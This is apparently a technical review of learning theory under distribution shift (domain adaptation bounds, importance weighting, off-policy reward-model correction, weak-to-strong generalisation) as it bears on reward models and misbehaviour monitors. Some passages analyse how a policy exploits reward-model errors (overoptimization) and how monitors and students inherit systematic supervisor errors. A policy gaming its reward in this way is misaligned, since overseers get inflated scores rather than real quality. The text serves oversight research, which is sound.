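A representation that maps each target input x to 2 − x instead would have worked. The target again covers 0 to 1 evenly, but now the points above 0.5 have the label 1 in both domains, so a rule with no source error has no target error. Both representations give the same source error and zero divergence, so choosing between them requires target labels.

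Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to recognise digits while hiding which of two image collections each digit came from. In four transfers between collections, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell. Source accuracy, the only accuracy a developer without target labels could have measured, kept improving.

### Label frequencies and preference pairs

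The digits occur with different frequencies in the different collections, and Zhao and colleagues proved that such a difference puts a lower limit on error. Let d_Y be the distance between the label distributions of the two domains, and d_Z the distance between their representations. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If d_Y is at least d_Z, then

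ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

The proof uses the fact that predictions depend only on the representation, so their distributions in the two domains are at most d_Z apart. In each domain, the distance between the predicted and true label distributions is at most the square root of the error rate. The triangle inequality then gives d_Y ≤ d_Z + √ε_S + √ε_T, and the bound follows by rearranging and squaring.

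For example, a monitor that flags misbehaviour might be trained on transcripts half of which contain misbehaviour, then used on transcripts of which only 1% do. If the representations match perfectly, d_Z is 0 and the error rates in the two domains sum to at least 0.14. A simpler argument raises this minimum to 0.49. With matched representations, the monitor flags the same share of transcripts in both domains, and its error rate in each is at least the gap between that share and the share that contains misbehaviour. Those two gaps sum to at least 0.49.

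Preference pairs in random order have balanced labels in every domain, so d_Y is 0 and the bound implies only that the errors sum to at least 0. The errors can still be large when the bound is 0. The one-dimensional example also has balanced labels, and Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is 0 there, although the errors sum to 1.

Randomly ordering the two responses also makes a reversal harder to detect. A linear head scores the feature difference φ(a) − φ(b), which changes sign when the responses are swapped, so random order makes every difference exactly as common as its opposite. A representation could therefore flip the sign of every Korean difference, making every correct answer wrong, without changing the distribution of differences. Matching single responses instead of differences might avoid this if, for example, excellent responses are rare and terrible ones are common in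 both languages, but that would be another assumption about the target.

Sorting the pairs by a visible property, such as by putting the longer response first, makes the frequency argument useful again. Swapping two responses swaps both the reward model's answer and the correct one, so its error rate does not change. But the label now records whether the longer response is better, and how often it is can differ between domains. For example, raters might prefer the longer response in 70% of source pairs and 40% of target pairs. If the sorted pairs have the same distribution of representations in both domains, the reward model chooses the longer response equally often in both, and its error rates in the two domains sum to at least 0.30. Measuring the target frequency to within five points would take about 400 target labels.

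### Learners that may decline

The main reply to these results is to let the learner decline. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. It either rejects the target or accepts it and outputs a rule, subject to two conditions:

- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, the rule's target error is at most O(λ) + ε, where O(λ) means some constant times λ and ε is a tolerance that the developer chooses.
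- **Completeness:** if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Completeness stops the learner from rejecting everything, but it still lets it reject any real shift, however harmless. A usable test has to accept more than the definition requires, and some of their tests do.

One of their methods compares the source and target averages of the input features, of products of two features, and so on up to a fixed degree. If any average differs noticeably, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the rule. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when the averages match, two low-degree polynomials differ by about as much in the target as in the source. The method works for classes in which every rule fits closely between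 two low-degree polynomials.

The main results cover the following classes, where d is the number of input features. A halfspace is a rule that outputs 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other.

| Class of rules | Assumed source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, with equal spread in every direction | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, with λ = 0 | Normally distributed | d^O(log 1/ε) |
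| Decision trees of size s | Uniformly random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Normal, or uniformly random bits | About d^(ℓ⁶/ε²) |

None of these results assumes anything about the distribution of target inputs. Older theory already implied a learner with a target error of at most 2λ + ε, but the known ways of computing the divergence it relies on take exponential time even for halfspaces. The new learners cannot efficiently handle some classes either, such as monotone rules, in which turning a feature on never changes the answer from 1 to 0. Klivans and colleagues proved that, even when λ = 0, certifying such rules takes at least 2^(0.04d) examples from one of the domains once the number of features, d, is large. This bound doubles with every 25 added features.

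Halfspaces through the origin matter most for oversight, because a linear reward head is one. The learner estimates the direction of the head's weights from source labels, then checks that no head with a similar direction disagrees with the estimated head on too many target pairs. This avoids a weakness of the HΔH divergence, which also counts disagreements between heads that the source labels have already ruled out.

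The guarantee is far from practical use. It assumes that feature differences follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution, and a real network's features may not. It also requires at least d⁴/(ε²δ) unlabelled target pairs, times a large constant. For 4,096 features and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about two quintillion pairs before the constant. If λ is 0, another method reduces this to about half a million, again before a constant, but disagreement between raters keeps λ well above 0. The polynomial method's proven limit on error is 32λ + ε, so it can certify a result better than a coin toss only if λ is below about 1.6%. In the earlier example of noisy preference labels, λ was at least 50%.

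Klivans and colleagues also proved that no such learner can avoid the dependence on λ, using another pair of worlds. In both worlds, source and target have the same inputs. The target labels match the source labels in the first world and are reversed in the second. Completeness requires the learner to accept in the first world. It sees the same data in the second, so it accepts there too and outputs a rule that is almost always wrong on the target. This doesn't violate soundness, because λ is 1 in the second world and the certified limit on error is useless. Klivans and colleagues call the construction contrived, because the source data contain too little information about the target for any method to succeed. But a partial reversal is realistic in oversight, because raters can receive new instructions for the same prompts and responses.

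*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to networks that output numbers. If its learner accepts, the target loss is at most the lowest source loss in the class, plus λ, plus ε. The loss is the square root of the average squared error, and λ is the lowest sum of source and target losses. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial. For deeper networks with general activation functions, it grows roughly as 2^(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε), where k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With ten neurons, a depth of three and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 1,265, ignoring constants, and language models have thousands of neurons per layer and dozens of layers.

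Noisy preferences would make this guarantee uninformative even with unlimited computation. Suppose the best model can predict each preference with only 75% confidence. Its loss is then √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.43 in each domain, so λ is 0.87 and the certified limit is at least 1.30, whereas always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.5. The learner also fits its own predictor by a form of polynomial regression, so the guarantee would apply to that predictor and not to a reward model a developer had already trained.

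### Where concept shift comes from in oversight

Tests on inputs can detect unfamiliar text but not a change in how labellers judge text. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists task instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and the available context among the factors that affect preference labels, but does not measure how much each matters.

Rating instructions are the easiest source of concept shift to notice, because developers write them. InstructGPT's rating instructions changed between training and evaluation. No analysis of prompts and responses would reveal this change, but comparing the two sets of instructions would. A developer could estimate the change's effect without labels from a new domain by asking a few raters to judge the same source pairs under both sets of instructions.

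Cultural differences are harder to find in this way, because nobody writes them down for the raters. They can also make matching the domains harmful. Suppose Korean users would reverse the English preference on 15% of translated pairs. A reward model that gives each translation the same answer as the original must be wrong on those pairs in one of the two languages, so its error rates in the two languages sum to at least 15%. A model that could recognise Korean might learn the different standard from a few Korean labels, but a representation that hides the language would prevent this. The same problem can arise within one language. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a reward model can have high accuracy on held-out pairs and still fail systematically for a minority of raters.

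On hard material, raters may make the same mistake for the same reason, for instance by preferring a confident false proof to a hesitant correct one. Adding raters corrects random errors but reinforces shared ones. If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If a misleading feature of the material lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Low agreement between raters would warn the developer about random errors, but shared errors can produce high agreement. Even labels from these raters in the target domain would not reveal shared errors, because a reward model that had learned the raters' mistakes would score well on those labels.

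## Reweighting labelled comparisons to match the target

Importance weighting estimates the target loss from source labels, without a joint error term. It requires that the standard of judgment be the same in both domains and that the source contain some of everything in the target.

### The identity and its two conditions

Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the probabilities of a comparison x in the source and in the target. The importance weight w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x) is how many times more likely x is in the target. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) gives

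target loss = Σ p_T(x) · loss(x) = Σ p_S(x) · w(x) · loss(x)

The right-hand side is an average over source comparisons, which have labels. The loss can be the logistic penalty from training or a count of errors.

Suppose 90% of source comparisons concern short chat replies and 10% concern long essays, while the target has equal numbers of each. A reward model gets 10% of the short comparisons and 30% of the long ones wrong, so its source error is 12%. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for short comparisons and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for long ones. The weighted source error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.30 = 0.20, which matches the target error.

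The first condition is covariate shift, which means that the distribution of x can differ between source and target, but the probability of each label given x must be the same. Reweighting needs this condition because the loss on x depends on its label. If target raters reversed a random third of the labels on long essays, the true target error would rise to about 27%, but the weighted estimate would stay at 20% because it uses only source labels.

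The second condition is overlap. If 30% of the target comparisons are in Korean and the source has none, the weighted average covers only the other 70%. The true weights then average 0.7 over the source instead of 1, so a developer who knew them would at least notice the gap. If the whole target is Korean, every source comparison has weight zero.

### Estimating the weights

Nobody can write down the probability of a text under "all English preference data", but the kind of domain classifier that estimates the divergence can also estimate the ratio. Let c(x) be its estimated probability that x comes from the target. With equally many examples from each domain, an ideal classifier outputs c = p_T / (p_S + p_T), so

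w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

This requires no target labels, but when c is close to 1, small errors in c change the weight a lot. Raising c from 0.984 to 0.990 raises the weight from about 60 to 99. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) limits the classifier's score in its theory so that no weight can exceed a fixed maximum.

### What large weights cost

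A few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate the average. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If 1% of 10,000 comparisons have a weight of 60, the other 9,900 must have an average weight of 0.404 for the overall average to be 1. The weights then sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 361,600, so n_eff is about 277. An unweighted accuracy of 70% on 10,000 comparisons has a margin of error of 0.9 points. With 277 effective comparisons, the margin is 5.4 points, slightly above the five-point limit for a useful estimate.

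The impossibility results for covariate shift allow an extreme version of this problem, in which only one source comparison in a million resembles a particular part of the target. If that part makes up 30% of the target, each such comparison has a weight of 300,000, and a sample that contains none of them gives an estimate that looks precise but is based only on the other comparisons.

### Weights in large networks

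Weighting changes a trained model only if the model has to sacrifice accuracy on some examples to do better on others. A network large enough to fit every training label can bring every penalty close to zero, where even multiplying it by 60 makes little difference. Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) that weights changed their networks early in training, but the effect faded over later passes through the data. Penalising large network parameters or using batch normalisation restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. A reward model that stops training at 72% accuracy has not fitted every label, so weights should affect it more than they affect a network that has memorised its data.

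A classifier's weights reflect every difference between domains, including irrelevant ones. If the target has mostly British spelling, comparisons with British spelling get large weights, even though spelling may not affect which response is better. To address this, later work by Jiao and colleagues uses source labels to learn a short list of features that predict the label, then estimates the weights from those features alone. Each new weight is the average of the original weights for all inputs with the same features, so irrelevant variation averages out.

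Computing the weights from features instead of the full input provably lowers the variance of the weighted loss, provided the features keep everything in the input that bears on the label. In a simple model with independent inputs and a constant prediction, each irrelevant input that shifts by an amount τ multiplies ordinary weighting's extra loss from limited data by 1 + τ²/3. Ten irrelevant inputs with τ = 0.9 multiply it by about 11, so ordinary weighting needs about 11 times as many labels to match feature-based weighting.

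If the features lose relevant information, concept shift can reappear in the representation, as in the Bodo example. The general version of the bound has a separate term for this, the average difference between the source and target label probabilities for the same features. Measuring this difference directly requires target labels.

Jiao and colleagues compared four variants on six datasets, none of which involved language models. The table gives the target accuracy of three variants on four of the datasets.

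| Dataset | Weights from learned features | Weights from original inputs | No weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (synthetic) | 91.1% | 81.6% | 84.8% |
| Blood | 74.4% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Haberman | 70.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Office-Caltech (images) | 68.9% | 67.2% | 66.7% |

All three variants make predictions from learned features. Weights computed from the original inputs lowered accuracy on Moon and made no difference on Haberman. Weights computed from the learned features performed best on all six datasets.

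But those image networks started from random parameters, while reward models start from pretrained language models. When the image networks were pretrained, feature-based weighting did worse than every listed alternative on three of the four targets. It scored 85.9%, 76.9% and 83.4% on those targets, compared with 95.8%, 87.5% and 100% for training without adaptation. These results are weak support for using the method on reward models.

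### Reinforcement learning moves the target

In the examples so far, the target exists before anyone trains the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) keeps moving the target toward responses that the reward model overrates.

If each score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread, then responses that score 4 points above average have an expected true quality only 2 points above average. The other 2 points are error. A reward model can therefore be unbiased on average over the source and still overrate nearly everything that a well-trained policy produces. The score then keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

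Developers usually slow this shift with a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from, but the penalty does not make the reward model more accurate on the new responses. New human comparisons would improve its accuracy there. Wu and Choudhury's DIAL method can update a reward model on new policy outputs without new human comparisons.

### Correcting the reward model with known probabilities

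This moving target has one advantage over other targets, which is that developers can compute the weights without a classifier. A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these probabilities to reweight the original comparisons. If π₁ is the starting model and π the current policy, a comparison between responses a and b has the weight

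w = π(a) π(b) / (π₁(a) π₁(b))

The probability of the prompt cancels because the prompts are the same. So does the probability that raters prefer a to b, because the raters' standard is the same.

The method works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons between the starting model's responses.
2. Train the policy against it for a fixed number of samples.
3. Compute the weights for the original comparisons and train a new reward model on them.
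4. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, and measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting model.

The overlap condition holds formally because a language model gives every response a probability above zero. In practice, a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in the data.

Weights on whole responses also grow very quickly. If each response has 100 tokens and the new policy makes every token 5% more likely, the weight of the pair is 1.05^200, or about 17,300. This matters for the method's error bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

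L(trained) − L(best) ≤ 4W · R + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

Here L is the average logistic penalty on the current policy's responses, and "best" is the reward model in the class with the lowest L. W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible penalty on one comparison, and n is the number of comparisons. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. With the 278,496 comparisons in the experiments, δ = 0.05 and score differences of at most 5, the last term is about 0.026 · W. For W = 60, this term is 1.5, more than twice the penalty of 0.69 for always predicting 50%.

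A developer can compute the weights of the comparisons in the dataset, but W must also cover every response missing from the dataset. Without labels on the new responses, L(best) is unknown, so the bound doesn't show how accurate the reward model will be.

Ackermann and colleagues first tested reweighting on a two-dimensional toy problem. Their reward model had only four hidden units, too few to fit the true reward everywhere, so the weights affected where it fit best. Three stages brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary training stalled.

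In the language experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork took the place of human raters. It labelled the comparisons and later judged how often the policy's response beat a reference response.

| Task and policy | Starting model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
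| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs and the others are single runs. With GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took 653 minutes instead of 549.

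The gains are large, but it is doubtful how much of them comes from the weights. To control the variance, the language experiments capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. No comparison could have a weight above about 1.002, and a pair lost a tenth of its weight only if it became about 10^46 times less likely. The weighted loss was therefore close to the unweighted loss.

An ablation on one run supports the same conclusion. Ordinary training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5% with the original reward model, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement came from the KL change. None of the ablations retrained the reward model without weights, so the remaining four points could come partly from using a fresh reward model whose errors the policy had not yet learned to exploit.

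### A bound on reinforcement learning under reward shift

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between a policy's measured and true performance. Measured performance is the average reward-model score minus the KL penalty, on n prompts with K responses each. True performance uses the true reward and the exact penalty. Both rewards range from 0 to 1. For a policy chosen before the evaluation, the gap is at most the sum of three terms, with probability at least 1 − δ.

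**Sampling error** is (1 + 2βτ) · (√(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2nK)). The penalty multiplies the log ratio log(π/π₁) by a strength β, and developers often clip the log ratio between −τ and τ. The developer chooses every quantity in the sampling error term. With n = 10,000 prompts, K = 8 responses to each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.04.

**Clipping error** is β times the average amount by which the log ratio exceeds the limit. If β is 0.05 and the log ratio exceeds the limit for 4% of responses, by an average of 5, the error is 0.05 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.01. Estimating it requires sampled responses but no labels.

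**Reward shift error** is 𝒞 · √L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. The coverage coefficient 𝒞 is the square root of the average squared importance weight, which equals √(n/n_eff) for a large weighted sample. In the earlier example with 277 effective comparisons out of 10,000, 𝒞 is 6. If the typical reward error on the source is 0.1, the error in the policy's average reward can be as large as 0.6.

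The three terms add up to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly uninformative. Real policies can shift much further. 𝒞 is always at least e^(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 10 gives a 𝒞 of at least 148. The typical source error would then have to be below 0.0034 to keep the last term under 0.5.

Tang and colleagues show that 𝒞 is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses. A domain classifier can estimate the prompt factor before training starts. The response factor depends on the final policy, so a developer can estimate it only after training. Even then, a sample may miss the rare responses with the largest weights. Limiting the KL divergence does not keep 𝒞 small, because 𝒞 can be huge even when the divergence is small.

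According to the paper, L usually cannot be observed from preference labels, because they do not fix the absolute level of the scores. The bound also assumes that the true reward is the same in both domains, which rules out concept shift. In practice, the bound can guide data collection, since comparisons on responses close to the policy's own reduce 𝒞, and more comparisons can reduce L.

### A useful bound where a program checks the answers

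Where an automatic check replaces the reward model, a bound can be both computable and informative. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove one for a language model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √((B ln 2 + 2 ln B + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

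Here m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled for each, and B is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model. The proof assigns shorter descriptions a larger share of the permitted failure probability, so the penalty is smaller for a simple change than for a complicated one.

Describing all 4 billion parameters at 16 bits each would make the penalty about 250, but accuracy can't exceed 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a large update first, then taught its behaviour to a second copy of the model in which only 3,984 numbers could change, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The resulting change for mathematics takes 7,726 bits to describe. With 456,285 problems and 64 answers each, the penalty is 8.6 percentage points, plus 2.2 points for measuring accuracy on a random 4,096 problems rather than all of them.

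Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the accuracy guaranteed by the bound was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. A developer can compute everything in the bound before deployment.

The same technique could bound a reward model's accuracy in its source domain. If a developer could compress a reward model to 3,700 bits and it still judged 72% of 33,000 independent comparisons correctly, the penalty would be about 20 points. The bound would then guarantee at least 52% accuracy, which is barely better than guessing.

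All of this assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. Even a change in wording can break that assumption. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that training rewards are the same for two policies that differ only on prompt formats absent from training. If 20% of test prompts use such a format, the two policies' accuracies can differ by 20 points. In one experiment, ordinary training with an automatic check raised a model's accuracy on medical image questions from 43.0% to 48.1%. With different prompt templates, the trained model scored 41.4% and the original model 42.4%.

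Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to new domains by running the checker on problems from those domains. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the description, because the new problems had no influence on training. With 1,000 new problems and 64 answers each, the guaranteed accuracy is about five points below the measured accuracy.

They applied this to all 12 transfers between their four domains. Training on mathematics raised the guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge to 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy, while training on database queries left the guaranteed accuracy on mathematics 4.0 points below the original model's. The theory did not predict which transfers would work, so they had to be measured with the checker. In a domain without a checker or reliable labels, a developer could only substitute the reward model's own judgments, whose accuracy there is unknown.

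## Theory of strong models trained on weak labels

An overseer can also fail in a domain where it has labelled every example, because many of its labels are wrong. A strong model trained on those labels might copy the mistakes, or it might become more accurate than the overseer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced an experiment at OpenAI to find out which happens. A small language model takes the place of the human overseer:

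1. Fine-tune the small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let it label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

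If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 10/20 = 50%. In experiments with models from the GPT-4 family, students typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. On the preference pairs used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10%, which would put the student at 62% in the example above. Calculating PGR requires true labels, so a developer who has only weak labels needs a theory to predict it.

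The bounds for domain shift don't help when a strong model is trained on weak labels. If the weakly labeled data is the source and the correctly labeled data is the target, both have the same inputs, so the divergence is zero and every importance weight is 1. The domains differ only in their labels (concept shift), so the joint error λ is at least the supervisor's error rate. If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of examples, the classical bound on the student's error is at least 20%, so it can never show that the student has improved on its supervisor.

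### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound that can. It applies to models that predict numbers. Let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between the predictions of f and g. Then

d(student, truth) ≤ d(weak, truth) − d(student, weak)

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Convexity:** if the student could learn two functions, it could also learn any weighted average of them. Linear heads on frozen features meet this condition.
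- **Realizability:** the true function is among those the student could learn.
- **Exact fitting:** of all those functions, the student is the closest to the weak labels over the whole distribution, not just on a sample.

The proof splits the supervisor's error into two parts, (weak − student) + (student − truth). Squaring and averaging gives

d(weak, truth) = d(weak, student) + d(student, truth) + 2 · average of (weak − student)(student − truth)

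The last term can't be negative. If it were, moving the student slightly toward the truth would also bring it closer to the weak labels. Convexity and realizability ensure that the student could have learned this new function, so the original student would not have been the closest fit. Dropping the last term gives the bound.

Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student differs from the supervisor by 0.12. The student's error is then at most 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. For a linear head, the last term is zero, so the student's error is exactly 0.18. The student drops the 0.12 of the supervisor's error that its features cannot express and inherits the 0.18 that they can.

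A developer can measure the disagreement of 0.12 without true labels, but not the supervisor's error of 0.30. If they trust the assumptions, they know that the student's error is at least 0.12 lower than the supervisor's, but they don't know whether the student's error is 0.18 or 0.80.

In experiments on synthetic data and three datasets of molecular properties, Charikar and colleagues found that a student's improvement over its supervisor closely matched the disagreement between them. They also used the bound to choose among students trained by different supervisors, picking the one with the smallest supervisor error minus disagreement. On one molecular dataset with eight supervisors, this picked the best student. That is modest evidence for the rule, since choosing the largest supervisor would have picked the same student. The rule also needs true labels to measure each supervisor's error.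 All eight students had true errors 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the simple bound. A second theorem allows for this by adding error terms for limited data and for a student that can't quite represent the truth. Halving the data term takes 16 times as many weak labels.

Reward models are trained with a logistic loss instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, and therefore the logistic loss. Convexity is harder to satisfy in this setting, because a single reward model usually cannot produce the average of the probabilities predicted by two reward models of the same kind. They therefore also prove a version for averages of k strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

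### When disagreement means the student is worse

Realizability is the assumption that makes disagreement a sign of improvement. When Charikar and colleagues removed it by having an eight-layer network supervise a two-layer one, the disagreement matched the accuracy that the student lost. Size alone doesn't show whether a student will gain or lose accuracy. When the researchers cut the data for learning features from 2,000 examples on each of ten tasks to 250 on each of five, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one and lost accuracy as its student.

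Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that unlabelled data can't settle the matter even when the student really is the stronger model. In their example, u, z and v are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student's features contain u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z, and its disagreement with the supervisor is 1. Two possible truths fit everything the developer can see:

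| True function | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |

With true labels, the student would have an error of 1 in both worlds. The disagreement bound would predict an improvement of at least 1, which is wrong in the first world because the student can't represent v.

A small set of true labels can show whether training a student on a supervisor's labels would help. In simulations with 2 to 256 supervisors, Li and Cai needed between about 100 and 749 true labels for a 90% chance of judging every supervisor correctly. The number stayed near 100 when the student's features missed the same part of every supervisor's predictions. These simulations used artificial data and linear students, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

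Even when realizability holds, the developer may be unable to tell which supervisors to use. Each linear student's disagreement with its supervisor then gives its exact improvement over that supervisor, but which student is best also depends on each supervisor's own error. Li and Cai show that the best weighting of several supervisors can then remain unknown, however much unlabelled data is available.

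### Correcting errors through neighbouring inputs

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses the similarity between inputs to explain how a strong model improves on its weak supervisor. The supervisor can leave some inputs unlabeled. In the paper's main example, it labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label.

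Each input has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases. A student is stable at an input if it gives the same answer to that input and all its neighbours. The theory also needs the data to satisfy expansion. One group of inputs expands to another at rate c if, for every sufficiently large subset of the first group, the subset's neighbours make up more than c·p of the second group, where p is the subset's share of the first. The theory treats each true label separately, so an input's neighbours count only if they have the same true label.

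Suppose 20% of the weak labels are wrong, the correctly labelled inputs expand to the wrongly labelled ones at rate c = 0.8, and the student is stable everywhere. If the student is right on 95% of the correctly labelled inputs, their neighbours include at least 0.8 × 95% = 76% of the wrongly labelled ones. Because the student is stable, it also answers those inputs correctly, despite being trained on wrong labels for them. Its true error is then at most 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 24% = 8.8%, less than half the supervisor's 20%.

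The developer can't observe the 95%, because nobody has marked which weak labels are correct. The theorem therefore uses D, the share of weak labels that the student disagrees with. With α for the supervisor's error rate, and a student that is stable everywhere,

true error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

If the student is right on exactly 76% of the wrongly labelled inputs, D is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 76% = 19.2%, and the bound is 19.2% + 20% × (1 − 1.2) = 15.2%. This is looser than 8.8% but still below the supervisor's 20%. With no expansion, c is 0 and the bound is D + α, which can never guarantee an improvement over the supervisor.

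### Neighbours in place of a divergence

The second part of the theory covers inputs without a weak label, treating them as the target and the labelled inputs as the source. The two groups don't overlap, so importance weighting doesn't work. Assume the unlabelled inputs expand at rate c to both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones, and let e be the student's error on the unlabelled inputs.

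1. The inputs it gets wrong have neighbours that make up at least c·e of the correctly labelled group. A stable student is wrong there too, so it disagrees with the weak labels.
2. The inputs it gets right have neighbours that make up at least c(1 − e) of the wrongly labelled group. The student is right there, so it disagrees with the weak labels again.
3. Adding these up gives D ≥ (1 − α)·c·e + α·c·(1 − e), which rearranges to

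e ≤ (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

With the same numbers as before, e is at most (0.192 − 0.16) / 0.48 = 6.7%. The full theorem adds about 1.3 points to this bound for each percentage point of unlabelled inputs where the student is unstable. It also can't certify an error below the size at which groups start to expand.

This is a domain adaptation bound with expansion in place of the divergence. Its advantage is that it ignores models that no sensible training would produce. For example, if an English preference pair and its Korean translation count as neighbours, the theory excludes the reward model that reverses its preferences in Korean, because that model is unstable under translation. The same model pushed the classical divergence to its maximum. A developer can measure this stability without labels by checking whether a reward model prefers the same response in both languages.

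The bound contains no λ, but the problem λ represented remains. When Korean users reverse the English preference, a pair and its translation have different right answers and no longer count as neighbours. Expansion then fails for those pairs, with no visible change in the unlabelled text or the model's stability.

Lang and colleagues show that expansion can be estimated from a finite sample, but their estimate uses true labels to separate correct weak labels from wrong ones. The estimate also requires finding the group of inputs that expands least. They have no efficient way to find this group, so they trained students on different samples and took the lowest expansion rate they found. They used paraphrases from a language model as neighbours, and their student was a linear classifier on sentence features.

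| Film reviews | Supervisor's error | Bound | Student's highest error in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class, labelled | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Second class, labelled | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| First class, unlabelled | – | 37% | 16% |
| Second class, unlabelled | – | 33% | 29% |

The bounds correctly distinguished the class where the student corrected its supervisor from the class where it did not, and all four were low enough to be informative. But the test covered only one dataset with two classes, and the bounds require true labels, which a developer could have used to measure the student's error directly.

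### Systematic errors

Both theories imply that a student will copy errors that follow a pattern it can learn. Suppose a weak reward model prefers the longer response whenever one is at least 200 words longer. The strong model's features almost certainly include length, so a linear head can express this bias and inherits it. Paraphrasing doesn't help, because it leaves the responses at roughly the same length. The neighbours of a wrongly labelled pair mostly have wrong labels too, so expansion fails.

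Burns and colleagues found signs of such copying. Students often agreed with their supervisors at a rate higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so they must have reproduced some of the errors. In reward modelling with a large gap between the two models, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about five points, but finding the peak requires true labels.

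Larger students, however, copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. Model capacity does not easily explain this, because a larger model should be able to fit the weak labels more closely. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simple training should produce perfect imitation, and therefore a PGR of zero. Some of the improvement probably comes from training briefly on limited data, which the exact-fitting assumption leaves out. They also warn that future models may represent human judgment very well, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors are today.

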